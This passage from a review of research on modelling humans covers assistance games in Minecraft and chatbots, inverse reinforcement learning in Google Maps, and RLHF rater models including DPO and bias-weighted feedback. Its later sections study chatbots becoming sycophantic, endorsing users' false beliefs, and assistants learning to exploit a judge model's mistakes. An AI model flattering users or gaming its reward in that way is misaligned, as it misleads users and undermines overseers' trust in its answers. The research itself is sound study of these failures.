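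Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models. Two were trained only to collect reward, one using PPO with a bonus for randomness, which approximates Boltzmann rationality, and the other using AlphaZero. Three imitated recordings of five people, who had built 18 houses between them, half of the houses alone and half with an expert helper. The last three used piKL, which searches for reward but favours actions to which an imitation model assigns high probability. The table shows the best imitation model and the piKL model based on it.

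| Human model | Log loss on people's actions when building alone | Share of house built alone in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, close to Boltzmann-rational | 12.2 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.9 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.9 | 41% |
| Imitation with search (piKL) | 2.0 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The nearly Boltzmann-rational model predicted people's actions worse than guessing uniformly among all 20,000 actions, which would score about 9.9. The imitation model predicted them best, but its small errors added up, so it built too slowly. The piKL model predicted almost as well and built nearly as fast as people.

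The researchers trained an assistant on each model and tested it with all eight. Assistants trained on the piKL models did best overall, and those trained on the two models that learned only from reward did worst. This is evidence against using Boltzmann rationality alone in a long task. However, six of the eight models relied on the same recordings of five people, which favoured assistants trained on those six. Only the assistant trained on the piKL model in the table later worked with real people.

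For comparison, Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistant the way companies often begin training chatbots. They trained a network to predict a builder's next action without seeing the plan, then fine-tuned it to imitate the expert helper. With the piKL human, this assistant built 3% of the house and the AssistanceZero assistant built 26%. The fine-tuning used only nine recorded houses, so more data might have narrowed the gap.

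Sixteen people then each built the same house alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with the AssistanceZero assistant and with an expert human helper, in varying order after a practice round. The researchers did not tell them which assistant they had. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05). They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for the human. They were particularly impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it often removed the remaining misplaced blocks.

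This is the strongest evidence so far that an assistant can infer a complicated goal while working with someone. But it tests only half of CIRL, because the assistant learned to respond to a fixed human model that did not plan its actions to teach the assistant.

### Language-model assistants

Laidlaw and colleagues outline how to train a chatbot in the same way. One language model would play a user with a task hidden from the assistant, the assistant would talk to it over several turns, and another model, given the task, would judge the result. This training should encourage the assistant to ask questions, because its reward would depend on the whole conversation.

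Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained assistants in very similar ways, varying only the simulated user. One was a language model instructed to role-play a person, and another was the same model fine-tuned on messages that real people had written to chatbots. The assistants had 3 billion parameters and did not see the user's aim, though the judges did.

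In a study with 283 participants, people preferred the assistant trained on the role-playing user to the untrained one 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. For the assistant trained on the fine-tuned user, the figure was 58%. The assistant trained on the role-playing user had earned higher rewards in training, but with a partner that was more cooperative and better organised than real people. Using a larger model for the simulated user helped only when that model was fine-tuned. As in Minecraft, a human model based on data from people produced the better assistant.

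*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies assistance games to language models without any training. Its method, REVOIR, has a language model list possible meanings of a request and score how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and asks one only if the expected improvement is large enough to justify asking.

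Suppose an assistant orders lunch for the office worker and thinks noodles are 60% likely to be right. The right lunch is worth 1, the wrong one 0, and a question or a correction subtracts 0.1. Ordering noodles at once is worth 0.6 on average, and asking first is worth 0.9. But if the worker can correct a wrong order before it goes out, ordering at once is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96, which is better than asking first.

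Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on simulated household tasks, such as making breakfast for someone with a hidden preference for non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56–59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. In a question-answering task, it was the only method that asked for less help overall when users could correct its answers. Language models played all the users, though REVOIR's internal model of the user differed from the simulated user it faced. The researchers left tests with real users to future work.

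### What remains untested

In the cooking, tile and Minecraft studies, the researchers gave participants the goal, so the studies test whether people can convey a goal they already know exactly. Someone planning their own house may not know what they want until they see part of it, whereas CIRL assumes that the human knows the reward function from the start.

The studies were also too short to test the prediction by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues that experienced users will adapt their demonstrations to the robot. The Minecraft participants built only one house with each assistant, so they had little time to learn how it behaved. None of these experiments gave a robot the chance to bypass an off switch, so they provide no evidence for the theorems about deference.

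Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive people, because the reward depends on the true goal, not on human approval. In Minecraft, a program can compute this reward by comparing the house with the plan. For most requests to a chatbot, the reward would come from another language model, and an assistant could learn to exploit that model's mistakes. For this reason, Suh and colleagues used different judges for training and for their benchmark tests. For coding, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest rewarding the assistant for passing tests the user cannot see, which would give it an incentive to fix bugs the user has missed.

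## Human models in route guidance and language-model training

Google Maps has used IRL to learn which routes travellers prefer, and developers of language models train chatbots on people's choices between pairs of answers. Both use far more data than the studies so far, but neither has a true reward function to check the results against.

### A planner with a limited horizon

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2024) applied IRL to a road network with 200 million states, each representing a road segment. As far as Rawat and Rust know, this is still the largest published real-world use of IRL. The data came from two weeks of trips by people using the app's navigation, with 110 million for training and 10 million for evaluation.

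The model of Ziebart and colleagues considers every possible route to the destination, which takes a lot of computing on a network this size. Barnes and colleagues limit the work with a horizon, H. They first use a standard shortest-path algorithm to find v₀(s), the reward of the best route from each segment s to the destination. They then repeat the following update H times, where s′ is the segment that action a leads to:

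Q_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + v_(h−1)(s′)

v_h(s) = log Σ_a exp(Q_h(s, a))

The modelled driver makes Boltzmann choices for H steps and then follows the best remaining route. At H = 0 this is essentially the noiseless model. At H = 1 it is the Boltzmann model for single actions, and with no limit on H it is the Boltzmann model for whole routes.

Barnes and colleagues compared these models in nine cities. They counted a prediction as correct only if the route with the highest inferred reward matched the traveller's route exactly. The simpler reward function in the table is a weighted sum of road features. The flexible one combines a neural network with a separate adjustable reward for every link in the road network.

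| Human model | Exact matches for car trips, simple reward | Exact matches for car trips, flexible reward |
|---|---|---|
| Noiseless (H = 0) | 42.4% | 46.8% |
| Boltzmann, single actions (H = 1) | 45.2% | 49.9% |
| Limited horizon | 45.5% | 50.3% |
| Boltzmann, whole routes (no limit) | 45.2% | 50.1% |

Allowing for mistakes clearly helped, but the choice of Boltzmann model made little difference. The limited horizon beat the next-best method by only 0.23 percentage points for cars (p = 0.051) and 0.18 for two-wheelers such as mopeds (p = 0.122). Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may weigh up all the routes within some distance and simplify beyond it, but differences this small are weak evidence for that. The limited horizon has a clearer practical advantage, because training with H = 10 was 70% faster than with the whole-route model.

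In the worldwide version, the flexible reward function had 360 million parameters and matched 49.6% of car trips exactly. A hand-tuned baseline, which took the fastest route with penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads, matched 42.8%. The headline 16% improvement is the relative gain between these two figures. The 24% improvement is for two-wheelers and comes only from the nine cities.

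### Why matching routes is a weak test of what travellers want

In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the model gave that segment a large positive reward. The reward corrected the map's mistake about which roads were open, the kind of mistake Steinhardt and Evans warned about. It works well for guidance as long as the gate stays open, but it would mislead anyone who read it as a preference for the road.

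The model also scores higher when it reproduces drivers' mistakes. If most people take a slow road because they don't know about a better one, a system that recommends the better road will score worse than one that recommends the slow road. Barnes and colleagues removed noisy and poor routes from the data, but acknowledge that their system will still learn some rewards that don't reflect what users want.

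The app may have influenced the data too. People using navigation have usually just been given a suggested route, and they may follow it without preferring it to the alternatives. A more direct test would show travellers the recommended route beside the one they took and ask which they would rather have driven.

### The rater as a Boltzmann chooser

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers train a reward model to assign scores that make these choices probable. They then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers without moving too far from its original behaviour.

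The reward model needs a human model, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which is Boltzmann choice between two options:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(βr_A) / (exp(βr_A) + exp(βr_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r_A − r_B)))

Developers usually set β to 1.

Suppose 75% of raters prefer answer A to B, and 75% prefer B to C. The reward gap in each pair is then log 3 ≈ 1.1, so the gap between A and C is 2.2. The model assumes that raters make fewer errors when the gap is larger, and it predicts that 90% will prefer A to C. It also treats the 25% who preferred B to A as having made an error. It assumes that they share everyone else's reward function, and that each of them would have a 75% chance of choosing A if asked again.

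Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, survey the methods in use and describe RLHF with this model as the standard approach, behind GPT-4, Claude and other leading systems. Many newer methods drop the separate reward model but keep the human model. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), relies on the fact that the ideal chatbot under the RLHF objective satisfies

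r(answer) = τ × log(π(answer) / π₀(answer)) + a constant for the prompt

Here π₀ and π are the probabilities of the answer before and after training, and τ is the weight on staying close to the original behaviour. The constant cancels when developers compare two answers to the same prompt, so they can put this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and train the chatbot directly on raters' choices. A few methods do change the human model. KTO, for example, uses "good" or "bad" labels on individual answers and borrows from prospect theory, in which losses weigh more than gains.

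A survey of published methods cannot show how much of a current commercial model's training depends on human comparisons. Some of that training needs no model of a rater. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) distinguishes preference-based training from tasks where a program can check the answer, for example with unit tests or a proof checker.

### Raters who miss a swapped answer

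If raters choose according to a stable reward function, one might expect them to notice when someone tells them they made the opposite choice. Wu (2026) tested this in *Aligning to Illusions* with 50 people recruited online, who each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After four of the comparisons, the next page showed the rejected answer under a heading that said they had selected it, and asked them to explain why it was better.

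Participants objected to 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants never objected. One participant had chosen an answer that used the planet Venus to explain why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

Wu concludes that the preferences entering RLHF depend heavily on how researchers elicit them. The experiment supports this only indirectly. It swapped the answers after participants had chosen, and only on the page that asked for their reasons, so a developer could still have trained on the original choices. In 34.5% of the swaps, the explanation matched the answer the participant had chosen, which suggests that many remembered something of it. In another 21%, it matched the swapped answer, and most of the rest were too vague to tell. Asking people to compare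 the same pairs again a week later would test stability more directly, but Wu leaves such retests to future work. Participants also agreed with the existing labels for these pairs only 56% of the time, which may matter more for training.

In a separate experiment, Wu flipped some of the labels in a public set of about 160,000 comparisons and trained reward models on the altered data. With 30% of labels flipped at random, the smaller model's accuracy on new pairs fell by only 4.5 percentage points, but the average gap between its scores for preferred and rejected answers fell by more than half. The Bradley–Terry model predicts this pattern. If 90% of raters prefer A to B, flipping 30% of the labels at random leaves 66% in favour of A. The inferred gap shrinks from 2.2 to about 0.7, but A still scores higher than B.

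Errors with a pattern did much more damage. When Wu flipped the labels on the 30% of pairs hardest to tell apart, the smaller model reversed 40% of the preferences it would have learned from clean data, close to the 44% it reversed when half of all labels were flipped at random. Real raters are probably least reliable on close pairs, but they are unlikely to get all of them wrong.

Replacing human raters with language models also causes problems. Wu asked 15 models to choose between answers and then told them they had chosen the other one. Nine of the models almost always noticed the error. But when Wu reported their choice correctly and urged them to reconsider, the typical model changed its answer about 91% of the time.

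### How a slight bias becomes sycophancy

Raters may also prefer an answer because it agrees with the user. A chatbot is sycophantic if it endorses a user's mistaken belief, and this behaviour often increases after RLHF. Shapira and colleagues explain how a small bias in the comparisons can have a large effect.

Suppose a user is wrong about something, and 60% of raters prefer an answer that agrees with the user over one that corrects the mistake. The Bradley–Terry model gives agreement a reward advantage of log 1.5 ≈ 0.41. Training then multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(b × reward), up to a constant, where b is the strength of the training. If the chatbot originally agreed 20% of the time, it will agree 27% of the time at b = 1, 65% at b = 5 and 94% at b = 10, even though 40% of raters preferred the correction.

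With many possible answers, the direction of the effect depends on the log-odds that raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one, averaged across such pairs. Shapira and colleagues prove that, if raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, the learned reward favours agreement on average exactly when these average log-odds are positive. The reward can therefore favour correction even when raters prefer agreement in most pairs. For example, if they prefer agreement by 60% to 40% in three pairs and correction by 95% to 5% in a fourth, the average log-odds are −0.43. Even then, strong training can increase agreement if a few agreeing answers have very high scores.

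To measure how often reward models score agreement above correction, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's wrong belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a chatbot generate several answers and kept the one with the highest score. Generating more answers made the chosen one more likely to be sycophantic on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less likely on the others.

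These results support the second half of the explanation, from reward to behaviour. They are weaker evidence for the first half, because a reward model might also score a wrong answer higher if it can't identify the right one. However, Shapira and colleagues cite earlier work in which raters tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after adjusting for truthfulness. They also cite a 2025 account in which OpenAI attributed a lapse in a chatbot's behaviour to giving short-term preference signals too much weight.

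As with the office worker's habit, a plain Boltzmann model wrongly counts the pull towards agreement as part of an answer's value. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreeing with false beliefs, just large enough to stop training from increasing sycophancy. In the example with 60% of raters, the penalty would be 0.41. They prove that this penalty changes the trained chatbot as little as possible. However, developers would need a reliable way to detect agreement, and training might exploit the detector's mistakes.

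### Raters who want different things

Assuming that all raters share one reward function causes a problem that more data cannot solve. Suppose half of all raters like short answers and half like long ones. The first group values a short answer at 2, a medium one at 0 and a long one at −2, and the second group reverses these values. Between short and medium, 88% of the first group choose short and 88% of the second choose medium, so the overall split is 50–50. Every other pair also splits evenly, so the data are identical to those from a population that doesn't care about length.

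Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, use an example of this kind to prove that one comparison per rater cannot identify the types of rater, no matter how many raters there are. An even split can also come from raters who see no difference between the responses but have to choose one. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines this ambiguity.

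Asking raters to pick the best of three answers can separate the groups. In the example, 44% would choose short, 12% medium and 44% long, while people who didn't care would choose each a third of the time. Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from economics showing that such choices reveal the full distribution of preferences if rewards are linear in known features and the features vary enough. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a model in which a rater's hidden tastes for different answers can be correlated, as in the example of the red and blue buses. Many varied comparisons from each rater would also work, but the number needed grows with the number of parameters in the reward function.

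The practical gain so far is modest. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and trained a separate model for each type they detected. For each of the two opposites, the best model predicted preferences correctly 58% of the time with three-way choices, up from 52% and 55% with pairs. For the third personality, accuracy fell from 65% to 63%.

When raters differ, fitting a single reward function can also favour the wrong answer. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, consider a large group with a mild preference and a small group with a strong one. Suppose 70% of raters prefer A by 1 and 30% prefer B by 10. The first group chooses A 73% of the time and the second almost never does, so A wins 51% of comparisons and gets the higher score, even though it is worth 2.3 less than B on average. The comparisons barely reflect how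 strongly the second group prefers B, because a rater who prefers B by 10 chooses it only slightly more often than one who prefers it by 5.

Aouad and colleagues propose fitting only which answer the majority prefers, not the size of the majority. They prove that this recovers the order of average rewards if preferences are spread symmetrically around the average. With simulated raters based on real people, the method reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. It would not help in the 70–30 example, where preferences are lopsided and the majority still chooses A.

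The idea of an average reward also depends on everyone having the same β. Otherwise, the raters who seem to prefer B by 10 may just be more careful than the others.

### A separate β for each comparison

Ghosal and colleagues fitted a different β for each kind of feedback. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, go further and give every comparison its own. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias. The comparison then gets

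β = logistic(k × (θ − D))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a choice with D = 0.3 gets a β of 0.88, and one with D = 0.7 gets 0.12. The judge assesses the choice and not just the question, so a rater who avoids a common trap still counts in full.

One such trap is the Linda problem. People read about a woman who was a committed student activist, and most judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This cannot be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Horter and colleagues used a collection of about 29,000 test cases covering 29 biases, each with a correct and a biased answer. They simulated raters who chose the biased answer three times out of four.

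A chatbot gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time before it was trained on these choices. Training with a fixed β lowered this to about 1.7%, whatever the value of β, while training with a separate β for each comparison raised it to 67.6%.

A question with three biased choices and one correct one shows why. The correct answer gets the higher reward if the β for the correct choice is more than three times the β for each biased one. In the example above, it is about seven times as high, so the correct choice outweighs the three biased ones combined.

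This also means that the outcome depends on the judge, not the raters. For 21 biases, the judge picked out the biased answer more than 85% of the time, and the chatbot's accuracy on each rose by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four biases on which the judge did little better than chance, or worse, accuracy rose by at most one point. Horter and colleagues also corrected the judge using 20 labelled examples of each bias, reversing its verdicts where it was systematically wrong. They compared their method with fixed and random βs, but not with a reward model trained on the judge's verdicts alone, which would have shown how much the human choices added.

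A low β also describes a biased rater inaccurately. It means that the rater chose almost at random, whereas someone misled by the Linda problem reliably picks the wrong answer. The method therefore discards suspect choices, although a model that accounted for the bias could learn from them. Discarding them is a reasonable precaution when nobody knows the exact form of the bias.

All the biased choices in these tests were simulated, and each question had an answer that the researchers could treat as correct. Horter and colleagues recognise that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism, but they defend doing so for biases that psychologists have studied for decades. Many RLHF comparisons concern matters such as tone or length, where no such research shows which choice is mistaken, so the judge's verdict would be another normative assumption.
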